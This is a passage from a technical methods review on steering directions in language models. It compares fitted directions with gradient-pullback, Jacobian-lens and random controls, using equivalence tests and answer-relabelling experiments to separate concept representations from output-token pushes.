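The pullback requires only the product of Jᵀ with one vector, which takes a single backward pass, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *FishBack*, a paper on choosing steering directions. Assembling all of J would take thousands of passes through the later layers for a model with 4,096 coordinates, where J has almost 17 million entries. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, computes the margin from the two logits, and uses automatic differentiation to find the margin's gradient at the chosen layer and token position. The software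 works backwards from the margin one block at a time, so the same pass can return the gradients at all layers. The gradients include the effects of the gains and the normalisation term, provided that the researcher differentiates the model's actual margin.

Differentiating the probability of A would be a mistake because the softmax flattens out when the model is confident. With only two possible answers, the gradient of p, the probability of A, is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the margin. This factor is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and about 0.0025 at a margin of 6, so the average gradient over prompts would mostly reflect those where the model was unsure.

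J and the gradient both depend on the prompt. A fitted direction is one fixed vector for all prompts, so a comparable control should also be fixed. The usual choice is the average of the gradients over the fitting prompts, taken at the layer and position where the fitted direction acts. The average should exclude the test prompts, because including them would give the control information that the fitted direction lacks.

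Scaling each gradient to length 1 before averaging keeps a few prompts with large gradients from dominating the average. If one prompt has the gradient (10, 0) and another has (0, 1), the plain average is (5, 0.5), which points almost entirely along the first prompt's gradient. The average of the scaled gradients is (0.5, 0.5). The plain average points in the direction that raises the mean margin fastest, while the scaled average points in the direction with the highest mean cosine similarity to the individual gradients.

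The length of the scaled average is worth reporting before it is rescaled for steering. The length is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and about 0.1 if there are 100 unrelated gradients. With 100 gradients, a length near 0.1 means no single direction raises the margin across these prompts, so a fixed control will be weak.

### Checking the linear approximation

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, while steering vectors are often large, so a test with a tiny step checks only whether the code computes the gradient correctly. The researcher adds and subtracts a small multiple ε of a vector v, divides the difference between the two margins by 2ε, and compares the result with q · v. Rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic can be larger than such a small difference, so 64-bit arithmetic is safer.

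A second test compares the predicted and real changes in the margin at the step size used in the experiment. For steering with αv, the linear approximation predicts a change of α(q · v). In the four-number model, the gradient at the early state of a false statement is (2, −2, 2, 2) when A means true, so a step of length 2 along it is predicted to raise the margin by 8. The real increase is 6, because the next block multiplies two of the coordinates the step changed.

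If the approximation is poor, the control may be weaker than the best output-derived direction, which would bias the comparison in favour of the fitted direction. The steering result is still valid, since the researcher measures how the control changes the answers. One remedy is to recompute the gradient at several points along the step and average the results.

The direction can remain accurate even when the predicted size is wrong. In a synthetic softmax model, Wang and colleagues took steps typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the range over which they could guarantee their estimate of the output change. Their computed direction still had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the exact optimum. The direction may be less accurate in a trained transformer, so this result does not replace the check on the model in question.

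### From a gradient to a steering vector

Strictly speaking, q is a linear functional, a rule that takes a proposed change δ in the hidden state and returns the resulting rate of change in the margin, q · δ. A steering vector is itself such a change. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but they behave differently when the units change.

Suppose the margin is x + y, so its gradient is (1, 1). If we measure the first coordinate in units a tenth the size, so that x′ = 10x, the margin becomes x′/10 + y and its gradient becomes (0.1, 1). Adding this gradient to the rescaled state changes the original coordinates by (0.01, 1). The direction of steepest increase has turned by almost 45 degrees, although the network is the same.

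To get a steering vector from a gradient, the researcher has to choose how to measure the size of a change. A metric M measures the size of a change δ as ½δᵀMδ. The smallest change that raises the margin by a given amount is then along M⁻¹q.

A linear probe's weights are also a functional, so researchers who steer with them have already chosen a metric, usually without mentioning it. A difference of means is a difference between states, so it is a vector. Its dot product with the pullback needs no metric because it is the predicted change in the margin, but the cosine between them does need one because it divides by their lengths.

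| Choice | Which changes count as small | Direction to add |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Short displacements of the hidden state | q |
| Fisher | Those that hardly change the predicted probabilities | G⁻¹q, with G = JᵀHJ |
| Causal inner product (last layer) | Those that shift all the vocabulary's logits by similar amounts | C⁻¹(a − b) |

*H is the covariance of the unembedding rows weighted by the model's current probabilities, and C is their covariance with equal weights.*

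The Euclidean choice sets M to the identity matrix and adds q itself. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) show in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* that ordinary straight-line steering makes the same choice. They object that it gives equal weight to all 4,096 directions of the hidden state, although most of them barely affect behaviour. It is useful for a control, however, because q raises the margin more, to first order, than any other vector of the same length. Since the usual comparison gives the fitted direction and the control the same length, the Euclidean pullback is the strongest control under the linear approximation.

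Wang and colleagues instead measure a change δ by how far it moves the model's predicted distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. To second order, this divergence is ½δᵀGδ. Most directions hardly move the prediction. In GPT-2 Small, the effective number of directions that matter ranged from about 18 to 131 out of 768, depending on the layer. G is therefore close to singular, so the method has to add a small multiple of the identity before inverting it. Oozeer and colleagues need the same correction for a related metric.

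If A and B held all the probability, the Euclidean and Fisher metrics would give the same direction, because the margin would then determine the whole prediction. The two directions differ only because of the other tokens, so Wang and colleagues tested whether steering with the Fisher metric changes those tokens' probabilities less. They steered three models towards verb forms such as "runs" instead of "run" and measured how much the rest of the distribution had changed once each method reached the same probability for the target form. The change was larger with the Euclidean metric, by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small and, at early and middle layers, 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. At about three quarters of the depth in the two larger models, the difference was no longer significant.

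The direction in these tests combined q with a Fisher correction orthogonal to it. In the larger models, this direction had a cosine of 0.5 with q, so at equal length it raises the target score only half as fast as q does, to first order. The correction has no first-order effect on that score. Yet in Qwen3-8B, runs with the correction reached 68 to 75 per cent of their targets, depending on the layer, compared with only 23 to 36 per cent without it. The linear approximation is evidently quite inaccurate at these step sizes.

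In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) start from the last layer. They note that training constrains only the model's output probabilities. Applying any invertible matrix to the unembedding rows and its inverse transpose to the final states leaves those probabilities unchanged, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates. Euclidean angles between the rows therefore have no guaranteed meaning.

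Their solution is what they call a causal inner product, which makes two concepts orthogonal if one can vary without the other, such as English versus French and male versus female. They estimate it from the unembedding matrix. It also converts a difference between unembedding rows into a vector that changes one concept without changing the others. Like the Fisher conversion, this one multiplies by the inverse of a covariance of unembedding rows, and at the last layer the two would coincide if the model gave every token the same probability.

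According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the orthogonality that Park and colleagues observed appears almost everywhere, including where it should not, so finding it among freely varying concepts is little reason to trust this inner product. The inner product also applies only to the last layer. Using it at an earlier layer would require carrying it back through J, as FishBack does with H.

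The Euclidean pullback is the sensible default for most studies because it matches how researchers already compare steering vectors. A Fisher version is worth adding if the fitted direction's advantage is that it leaves the rest of the output intact, because a Euclidean control might do worse on that comparison only by disturbing unrelated tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens computes something close to the pullback for every token in the vocabulary, and they treat its vectors as the contents of an internal workspace. For each layer, they take the Jacobian from the hidden state at one position to the final state at the same position or a later one. They average it over pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. Multiplying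 the unembedding matrix by this averaged Jacobian gives one row per token, each a direction at the earlier layer that tends to make the model produce that token, now or later in the text.

The Jacobian is averaged over prompts because the Jacobian of a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the way that prompt uses the word. A hidden state is then read by multiplying it by the averaged Jacobian, normalising the result and applying the unembedding matrix. The logit lens does the same without the Jacobian.

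The difference between the lens vectors for A and B can serve as a pulled-back control. Apart from the normalisation term, it equals the average of the individual gradients, because the average of Jᵀu over prompts is the averaged Jacobian's transpose times u. The basic definition uses the raw unembedding rows, so the gains have to be included separately, as *J-Comm* (2026) does in a method for passing internal states between models. *J-Comm* also scales each token's vector to length 1. For a control, subtracting before scaling is better, because scaling A's and B's vectors separately changes the direction of their difference.

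An average over general text can also miss routes that matter in the experiment. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens's response to a direction is the product of three factors: the average size of the direction's effect on the final state, the consistency of that effect across later token positions, and its consistency across contexts. A direction with strong but opposite effects in different contexts can therefore cancel out in the average. They also warn that an averaged Jacobian may not behave like any of the individual Jacobians. If a model uses a route to choose letters only in multiple-choice prompts, a lens fitted on ordinary text may show little of it, so gradients from the task's own prompts are a stronger control.

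The lens can still help when the relevant tokens are unknown. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks all tokens by the inner product of their lens vectors with a fitted direction, and separately approximates the direction by a nonnegative combination of a few lens vectors. The tokens at the top and bottom of this ranking are good candidates for an output control.

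An informal attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2 failed. On 60 held-out prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The logit lens also did better on tokens further ahead, where the Jacobian lens should have the advantage. The Jacobian lens was first fitted on only 30 text sequences, but using 150 barely changed the result for GPT-2 small. The logit lens is known to work fairly well on GPT-2, so the result may not carry over to larger or newer models.

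This failure concerns reading whole hidden states, which is a different task from steering. The Jacobian J describes how the final state responds to a small change in an earlier hidden state h. Multiplying the whole of h by J leaves out the constant part, f(h) − Jh, which may be large. The lens could therefore read GPT-2's hidden states badly and still supply good steering directions.

### Plain and pulled-back directions in Minerva-7B

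In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) directly compared reading with intervening. They tested Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained mainly on Italian and English, on 125 prompts that covered 25 facts and introduced a falsehood about each in five ways. The model answered 29 prompts incorrectly. In 25 of these cases, the Jacobian lens ranked the true answer's token in the top ten at some point between 61 and 94 per cent of the model's depth. Most of the 25 came from questions that took the falsehood for granted, such as one asking how many people live in London, the capital of France.

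For these 25 prompts, they ablated the direction of the false answer's token at every position and at every layer in that range, then had the model answer again. Ablating the plain unembedding direction restored the true token in 12 cases, and ablating the Jacobian direction restored it in 13. Only the Jacobian direction worked on three prompts and only the plain direction on two, so there is no sign that the Jacobian helped. Human annotators who did not know which intervention had produced each answer accepted 11 of the answers from the Jacobian ablation as corrected, and none from ablating a random direction.

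The lenses differed more when Davide and Collovà used them only for detection. The Jacobian lens found the true token in 25 of the 29 wrong answers, and the logit lens found it in 21 of those 25. They conclude that the Jacobian is necessary for reading a suppressed truth but not for removing the falsehood. The claim about reading rests on four prompts (p = 0.125) and on the cutoff at rank ten. The logit lens placed the true token at ranks 17 to 21 in those four cases, so a cutoff at rank 25 would have caught them too.

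The ablation result provides little evidence about the layers where a pullback should matter most. Davide and Collovà ablated all the layers in the later part of the model at once, and the two lenses give nearly the same readings there. They also fitted their lens on 100 sequences and used the false token's own row instead of a difference between two rows. A fairer test of the pullback would intervene at one middle layer at a time, as in the tool-calling experiments.

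They also ablated the direction of a linear probe trained to separate true from false premises. This changed three answers, none of them to the true one. However, the ablation covered layers 19 to 29, where the probe was only about 61 per cent accurate. Its accuracy peaked at 77 per cent at layer 10. The result shows that the probe's direction did little in the later layers, but not what it does where the probe is most accurate.

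### Averaging over both answer codes

A pullback computed under one answer code can resemble a latent representation. In the four-number model, the first coordinate of the early state is a latent representation of truth, so the concept direction is (1, 0, 0, 0). The gradient of the margin of A over B at that state is (2p, 2c, 2, 2), where c is the truth of the statement and p is the answer code. Averaging the gradient over true and false statements with p = +1 gives (2, 0, 2, 2), which has a cosine of 0.58 with the concept direction.

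The fitted direction resembles the one-code pullback because the model uses the concept to choose its answer. When A means true, making a statement look truer also raises A's score, so the gradient must have a component along truth. A substantial cosine between the two directions therefore can't show that the fitted direction merely raises a token.

Under the other code, with p = −1, the average gradient is (−2, 0, 2, 2). Averaging over both codes gives (0, 0, 2, 2), whose cosine with the concept direction is 0. This code-balanced pullback keeps only what raises A regardless of what A means. Adding it, scaled to the length of the early difference of means, to the early state of a false statement under the fitting code still raises the margin from −2 to 3.66, while adding the difference of means raises it to 2. Balancing doesn't change the pullback at the late state, where its cosine with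 the late difference of means remains 0.5.

The tokens have to stay fixed during this averaging. If the researcher instead differentiates the margin of whichever label means "true", which is A over B under one code and B over A under the other, the token components cancel and the average is (2, 0, 0, 0), the concept direction. The researcher would then use the latent representation as the output control and wrongly conclude that the fitted direction was only an output handle.

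In a real model, balancing works only if the model follows both codes. If it keeps answering A for true statements after the prompt has swapped the labels, the truth component has the same sign in both sets of gradients and doesn't cancel when they are averaged. The researcher should therefore check the model's accuracy under each code first, use the same statements in both sets, and scale every gradient to length 1 so that neither code dominates the average.

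## When does a control count as matching the fitted direction?

A control matches the fitted direction if it reproduces that direction's effects within a margin the researcher set in advance. The researcher must also choose which effects to compare, because the measures can disagree sharply. Gao and colleagues compared their fitted directions with the average gradient of the letter margins, scaled to the same length. The mean cosine between the two was only 0.33, which suggests a clear mismatch, yet the gradient moved the answers 1.94 times as far as the fitted direction did towards the letter that had stood for the target label during fitting. The plain difference between unembedding rows moved them 0.71 times as far as the fitted direction.

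### What each comparison can miss

A high cosine between the control and the fitted direction can be misleading, as can a low one. Even at a cosine of 0.99, the component of the fitted direction orthogonal to the control is 0.14 times as long as the fitted direction itself. In the tool-calling experiments, a component of about that relative length accounted for nearly all of the last-layer effect in Gemma 3 4B.

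Comparing average effects at equal length favours the pullback, so a control with a larger average effect than the fitted direction can still count as a match. The researcher can shorten the control until the two average effects agree on validation prompts, then keep that length for the test. Equal averages are then weak evidence of a match, so the conclusion has to depend more on the other comparisons.

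A dose curve plots the effect against the steering strength α. Two directions that have similar effects at small α can have different effects at large α, where the margin no longer responds linearly. Gao and colleagues used the gradients of the letter margins to predict how steering would change those margins. The predictions explained about 91 per cent of the variance at α = 0.2 but only 68 per cent at 0.8, the strength of their main experiments. The curve should also include strengths at which neither direction flips almost every answer, because two directions that each flip 98 of 100 answers will look alike even if their other effects differ.

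Two directions with the same average effect can also affect individual items differently. If each flips 60 of 100 answers, they may share as few as 20 of those flips or as many as 60, and they would share about 36 if the flips were unrelated. Counting shared flips can overstate the match, though, because any push towards A flips the answers that were nearly tied. Correlating the changes in margin across items is a better test. To set a standard, the researcher can fit the direction on two separate halves of the training data and measure how well the two fits agree, since no control can reasonably be expected to agree with the fitted direction better than a second fit does.

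The margin also depends only on two tokens. One direction may raise A's logit while another lowers B's, and either may shift probability among unrelated words. Recording the logits of A and B separately, along with the change in the rest of the distribution, reveals these differences. But they aren't necessarily evidence of a concept, because they may come from the metric chosen for the pullback.

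### Why a non-significant difference is not a match

An ordinary significance test assumes that the control and the fitted direction have equal effects, and measures the evidence against that assumption. A small or noisy experiment will provide little such evidence, so a researcher could appear to confirm a match by testing too few items.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the effects differ by at least the chosen equivalence margin. Suppose the fitted direction raised the logit margin by 2.0 on validation prompts, and the researcher counts a control as a match if its effect is within 0.2, or 10 per cent, of that. For each test item, the researcher subtracts the control's effect from the fitted direction's effect. In both of the invented experiments in the table, these differences have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 1.0.

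| Test items | Standard error | p-value for "no difference" | 90% confidence interval | Result with a margin of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.224 | 0.66 | −0.29 to 0.49 | Undecided |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.02 to 0.18 | Match |

The ordinary significance test is misleading in both cases. With 20 items, the difference is not significant, although the fitted direction's effect might be a quarter larger than the control's. With 400 items, the difference is significant but too small to count under the researcher's own rule.

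The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one against a difference of +0.2 or more and one against a difference of −0.2 or less. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. With 400 items, the observed mean is two standard errors below the upper limit (p = 0.023) and six above the lower one. A mismatch can be claimed only if the whole interval lies above 0.2 or below −0.2. If the interval includes either limit, the result is inconclusive.

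The researcher needs only the test against +0.2 to find out whether a push on the output is enough to produce the steering result, because it doesn't matter whether the control does more. Claiming that the two directions behave alike requires both tests for every measure the researcher listed in advance. Requiring all the measures to pass at the 5 per cent level keeps the chance of a false match at or below 5 per cent. Trying several controls and accepting any that matches raises that chance and requires a correction.

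The standard error must also account for related items. Gao and colleagues resampled whole groups of items that shared a setting and a behaviour, because treating such items as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

### Isotropic and covariance-matched random directions

An isotropic random direction is equally likely to point any way. To draw one, the researcher samples each coordinate independently from the same normal distribution and rescales the result. *DecodeShare* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the directions that many tasks share during text generation, proves that a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains on average k/d of a vector's squared length. For 8 dimensions out of 4,096, that is about 0.2 per cent.

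Real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, so they easily exceed this baseline. Suppose a state has four coordinates with variances 7, 1, 1 and 1. An isotropic vector has on average a quarter of its squared length in the first coordinate, while the states have 70 per cent of their variance there. A difference of means also tends to point more along that coordinate than the others, whatever the labels stand for.

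A covariance-matched random direction reproduces this unevenness. Gao and colleagues centre the n training activations H₁ to Hₙ, draw a standard normal number εᵢ for each, and compute

r = (ε₁H₁ + … + εₙHₙ) / √(n − 1).

The vector r then varies as the activations do but is unrelated to the labels. The difference between the means of two random halves of the training data has the same property, up to scale.

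Averaging the effects of random directions can make them look weaker than they are. Gao and colleagues restricted covariance-matched random vectors to the subspace that affects the letter margins, and scaled them to the length of the fitted direction's component in that subspace. These vectors changed the option probabilities almost as much overall as the fitted component did, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.091 against 0.103. Yet they moved the margin towards the fitting token by only 0.009 on average, compared with 0.207 for the fitted component. Gao and colleagues conclude that lying in the subspace is not enough and that a vector's alignment within it matters. However, a random vector r is as likely as −r, so positive and negative effects would largely cancel in the average even if every vector moved the margin strongly. Comparing the typical size of the individual effects would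 be fairer.

### Splitting a direction by output sensitivity

A researcher can also split the fitted direction into a part that lies along the gradients of the answer margins and a part that doesn't. Gao and colleagues computed the gradients of the three letter margins on training prompts, scaled each to length 1, and used a singular value decomposition to find the few directions that best summarise them. They kept 4 to 16 directions, depending on the model. These captured 92 to 95 per cent of the squared length of the gradients on validation prompts.

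If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span this output-sensitive subspace, the two parts of the fitted direction v are

v∥ = UUᵀv and v⊥ = v − v∥.

Two ratios describe the split:

energy fraction = |v∥|² / |v|²

effect retention = effect of v∥ / effect of v.

Low energy with high retention seems to show that a small, token-related component of the direction produces nearly all of its effect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a component with 15.4 per cent of the energy retained 96.3 per cent of the effect on the fitting token.

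### Why high retention is nearly automatic

Retention near 100 per cent would be expected for almost any direction that steers the answer. To first order, adding v changes the margin by g · v, where g is the gradient of the margin. If the subspace contains g, projecting g onto it changes nothing, so UUᵀg = g. Since UUᵀ is symmetric,

g · v∥ = g · (UUᵀv) = (UUᵀg) · v = g · v.

The part inside the subspace therefore has the same effect as the whole direction, and the remainder has none. The proof holds for any v, whether v represents truth or only raises A.

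This result hardly changes if the subspace misses a little of the gradient. In Gao and colleagues' models, the subspace captured an average of 93.4 per cent of the gradient's squared length, which leaves a missing part 0.26 times as long as the whole gradient. If the fitted direction is unrelated to that missing part, the cosine between them is typically 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions. A fitted direction with a cosine of 0.33 to the gradient would then lose only about 1 per cent of its effect. The loss is larger if the subspace is too small. When Gao and colleagues used only two dimensions per model, the part inside the subspace kept 73 per cent of the effect and the remainder had 20 per cent.

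The four-number model shows how misleading the split can be. Its early direction changes the concept of truth, and its late direction acts only through the planned token. For both directions, the gradients under the fitting code, where A means true, define the subspace.

| Measure | Early direction (2, 0, 0, 0) | Late direction (2, 0, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Part inside the gradient subspace | (0.67, 0, 0.67, 0.67) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
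| Energy fraction | 33% | 25% |
| Change in margin, whole direction | +4 | +4 |
| Change in margin, part inside | +4 | +4 |
| Change in margin when A means false, whole direction | −4 | +4 |
| Change in margin when A means false, part inside | +1.33 | +4 |

Both directions retain 100 per cent of their effect under the fitting code, and the true concept direction has the larger energy fraction, so neither ratio identifies the output handle. Relabelling identifies it, because the late direction still pushes the model towards A, while the early direction now pushes it towards B, the token that now means true.

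In the last row, the early direction has no component along the planned token, but its projection does. Projecting replaces part of the change in truth with a push on the token that has the same effect under the fitting code. After relabelling, the projected part raises A, although the original direction lowers it. A researcher who relabelled the answers but tested only the projected part would therefore mistake a concept direction for an output handle.

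Retention is more informative when the subspace does not contain the gradient of the quantity being measured. In the example, projecting onto the code-balanced pullback, (0, 0, 2, 2), retains all of the late direction's effect and none of the early direction's. The researcher has to average the gradients over both codes before building the subspace. Otherwise, the subspace contains both separate gradients, and therefore the whole early direction, so retention is 100 per cent again.

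Gao and colleagues measured retention after relabelling, so their figure is automatic only to the extent that the subspace also captures the gradients of the relabelled prompts. They also tested the subspace built from the A/B/C margins on prompts with other answer tokens, where it retained 95.0 per cent of the effect with X/Y/Z and 83.3 per cent with 1/2/3. These figures are less automatic, but the gradients for different sets of tokens may overlap heavily. The whole direction also had much less effect with numbers than with A/B/C.

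The energy fraction is informative only against a suitable baseline. For the subspaces of Gao and colleagues, isotropic vectors would have an average energy fraction below half a per cent, so almost any direction fitted to activations might look exceptional. Covariance-matched vectors show how much energy a direction would have in the subspace merely because activations vary more there. To compare effects, Gao and colleagues rescaled these vectors' parts inside and outside the subspace to the lengths of the fitted direction's parts. Rescaled vectors can't serve as a baseline here because they have the same energy fraction as the fitted direction. Even an exceptional fraction would show only that the direction leans towards the output, which a concept direction may also do.

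### Removing the rows of chosen tokens

Removing the unembedding rows of particular tokens from a direction is a narrower test than removing the gradients. An added vector can affect the output by two paths. On the direct path, the residual stream carries the vector unchanged to the last layer, where the unembedding matrix maps it to logits. On the indirect path, the later blocks respond to the vector and write their own changes into the stream. The Jacobian of the later layers gives both effects to first order. It is J = I + M, where the identity matrix I gives the direct path and M the indirect one. Removing the rows blocks only the direct path to those tokens, while removing the gradients blocks both.

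Gupta (2026), in *Liar, Liar*, proposes a test of this kind for directions that are meant to reduce deception. It is an unreviewed manuscript on a personal website and reports no experimental results. The researcher chooses a set of telling tokens, such as "lie", "trick", "true" and "honest", and corrects their unembedding rows for the final normalisation. With these rows in a matrix A, the projected direction is

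v − A⁺Av,

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. This is the smallest change to v that removes its direct effect on every chosen token. Gupta then divides the projected direction's effect on a deception benchmark by the original effect. A ratio near 0 would support the view that the direction merely shifts a few words, and a ratio near 1 would mean that it works through later computation.

The ratio cannot show whether that later computation uses a concept or a planned token. In the four-number model, neither the early nor the late direction has a component along the raw output direction, so both would score 1. The tool-calling experiments, which removed output rows in a similar way, do not settle the question for the middle layers either. Gupta accepts that claims about an upstream representation need independent evidence, such as showing that the direction generalises to new settings and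 identifying the circuits that use it. Gupta also warns that the projected direction can still act directly on tokens outside the chosen set, such as a synonym of "lie" that the researcher left out.

Extending the set to the whole vocabulary does not solve this problem. Llama-2-7B has 32,000 unembedding rows that span their 4,096-dimensional space, so any vector v is a weighted sum of rows. If v is orthogonal to every row, it is also orthogonal to that sum, which is v itself. Then v · v = 0, so v is the zero vector. Projecting all the rows out of a direction would therefore leave only the zero vector, which cannot be used for steering.

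Correcting for the final normalisation creates one exception for each prompt, the direction of the final state, because the corrected rows have no component along it. The final state differs from prompt to prompt, so it can't serve as a fixed steering vector. Networks with few outputs can have many more exceptions. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) studies an image classifier with 192 dimensions before its last layer and only 100 classes, which leaves at least 92 dimensions that have no effect on the output.

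### A subspace that does not come from the answer margin

Shao and colleagues avoid automatic retention by finding their subspace without gradients or answer tokens. They recorded hidden states while models generated text for eight benchmarks and ran a principal component analysis on the pooled states. A component counted as shared if it accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of the retained variance in every task. At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, 109 components qualified. But the set depends on the choice of tasks. With thirteen benchmarks, no component met the threshold in all of them, and 35 met it in at least eight.

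They then removed the shared part from steering directions for three tasks with two possible answers. That part had 15 to 16 per cent of the directions' energy, about the same share as the output-sensitive part in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Without it, the directions still had 81, 94 and 156 per cent of their original effect, whereas the remainder in Gao and colleagues' experiments had only 1 per cent. The models and tasks differ, but the results fit the proof: removing a similar share of energy eliminates the effect when the subspace comes from the gradient of the measured margin, but may not otherwise.

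Their ablation experiments also show why comparing a direction and its control at a single strength is risky. Removing the shared subspace reduced accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 51.7 to 21.7 per cent. A control that used the same number of other dimensions, scaled to match the average squared change in the states (the energy), left accuracy at 47.8 per cent. At one and a half times the strength, the scores were 21.0 and 24.0 per cent, both close to the 20 per cent expected by chance on five-option questions. The control probably became almost as damaging because it had to subtract more than the whole component to match the energy. A second control avoided this by fully removing 1,843 other dimensions with about the same total energy as the shared subspace, and accuracy stayed at 54.0 per cent. This is good evidence that the effect depends on which directions are removed as well as on their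 energy.

Shao and colleagues tested whether the shared subspace only served to produce the output tokens by splitting a 32-dimensional version of it into a 3-dimensional readout slice and a 29-dimensional core. Removing the slice raised accuracy by 0.8 points, while removing the core lowered it by 16.8 points. The core had almost ten times as many dimensions, so its size may explain part of the difference.

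Another of their tests, much like effect retention, has a result guaranteed by its design. They removed the shared component, collected the questions that the model now got wrong, and restored the component from the original run. Restoring it at every generation step corrected all of these answers in all nine combinations of model and layer, but it had to, because putting back exactly what the ablation removed, at the same layer and steps, recreates the original run. Restoring it at a single step doesn't guarantee recovery, and this corrected 65 to 100 per cent of the answers.

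Shao and colleagues also found that removing a subspace affects accuracy only if the subspace comes from the same kind of hidden state the researcher intervenes on. Across seven benchmarks, removing 48 dimensions estimated from generated tokens lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average. Removing 48 dimensions estimated from the last prompt token changed it by 0.2 points, about as much as removing random dimensions. For free-text answers, a control built only from the last prompt token could therefore fail to match the fitted direction even if that direction is an output handle.

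## Does the direction follow the concept or the token when the answers are relabelled?

Swapping the meanings of the answer tokens tests whether a direction represents the concept or promotes a particular output token. The researcher fits the direction under the original labelling, fixes its layer, token position and steering strength, and then applies it to prompts with the labels swapped. A direction that represents the concept should make the token that now stands for the concept more likely, whereas an output-token direction should still promote the token that stood for it during fitting.

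### Both outcomes in the four-number model

In the four-number model, relabelling means setting p to −1, so A stands for false and B for true. The directions fitted under the old code are (2, 0, 0, 0) at the early state and (2, 0, 2, 0) at the late state. The table gives the logit margin of A over B when the researcher adds these directions.

| Statement | Correct answer now | Unsteered | Early direction added | Late direction added |
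|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | B | −2 | −6 | 2 |
| False | A | 2 | −2 | 6 |

The early direction pushes both answers towards B, so the model classifies the false statement as true, while the late direction pushes both towards A, so the model classifies the true statement as false.

In practice, a direction may partly follow the concept and partly the token. Let e₁ be the change in the margin of A over B under the fitting code, and e₂ the change in the same margin after relabelling. If the two contributions add, the token contributes (e₁ + e₂)/2 and the concept contributes (e₁ − e₂)/2. For the early direction, e₁ is 4 and e₂ is −4, so the token contributes 0 and the concept contributes 4. For the late direction, e₁ and e₂ are both 4, so the token contributes 4 and the concept contributes 0.

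This test, like averaging a pullback over both codes, works only if the model follows the new code. If it doesn't, a concept direction will keep raising A, and the researcher will mistake it for an output-token direction.

Models can often follow a new assignment of letters to answers. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) asked three models how soon a patient should seek care, with four options lettered A to D. They then tried all 23 other ways of assigning the letters for each of 60 cases. The models kept their original recommendation in about 64, 80 and 83 per cent of trials, but repeated their original letter no more often than chance. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) had models judge answers with the letters X and Y, once under each assignment of the letters. Once corrected for the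 assignment, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.917 to 0.975.

### Social norms under six answer codes

Gao and colleagues built their norm directions from pairs of prompts with the same setting and behaviour but different labels. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. They fitted separate directions from taboo to normal, from taboo to expected and from normal to expected, each on up to 2,048 pairs. They took the hidden states from the last prompt token, about three quarters of the way through the model, and added the direction at the same place with a strength of 0.8.

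The test set had 512 pairs for each contrast, with combinations of setting and behaviour that did not occur in training. The four models were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The prompts were plain text, without the models' usual chat formatting.

Three labels can be assigned to three answer tokens in six ways, which gives six answer codes. Under each code, the old-token effect measures how far steering moves the score margin towards the token that stood for the target label during fitting. The label effect measures how far steering moves the margin towards the token that stands for that label under the current code.

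| Meaning of A / B / C | Old-token effect | Label effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (fitting code) | 4.63 | 4.63 | 0.00 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 | 3.00 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 | 3.17 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 | 4.04 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 | 3.33 |

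*Changes in log-likelihood margins measured by Gao and colleagues, averaged over models and contrasts, after subtracting the effects of random directions.*

The direction follows the old token under all five new codes. The token's effect is positive for 94 to 98 per cent of test pairs, while the label effect ranges from clearly positive to clearly negative.

The six codes together also give an estimate of how much the old token and the label each contribute. Every token carries every label equally often across the codes, so averaging separates a push on fixed tokens from a push on labels, again assuming that the two add up. The average effect is 3.60 for the old token and 1.02 for the label, so the token accounts for almost four fifths of the total. The assumption that they add up seems reasonable here, because the same calculation on the five new codes alone predicts an effect of 4.60 under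 the fitting code, and the measured effect is 4.63.

Gao and colleagues got a similar result with Inference-Time Intervention, which steers the outputs of selected attention heads instead of the whole hidden state. By the same calculation, the old token contributes 6.7 and the label 0.6. These figures exclude Llama, where the method failed to raise the target's score in validation even under the fitting code.

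### Letter, place in the series or row

In those prompts, A was always in the first row of the list, B in the second and C in the third, so a direction that seems to raise C might instead raise the last option. To distinguish these, Gao and colleagues crossed the six assignments with three sets of identifiers (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six row orders, giving 108 conditions.

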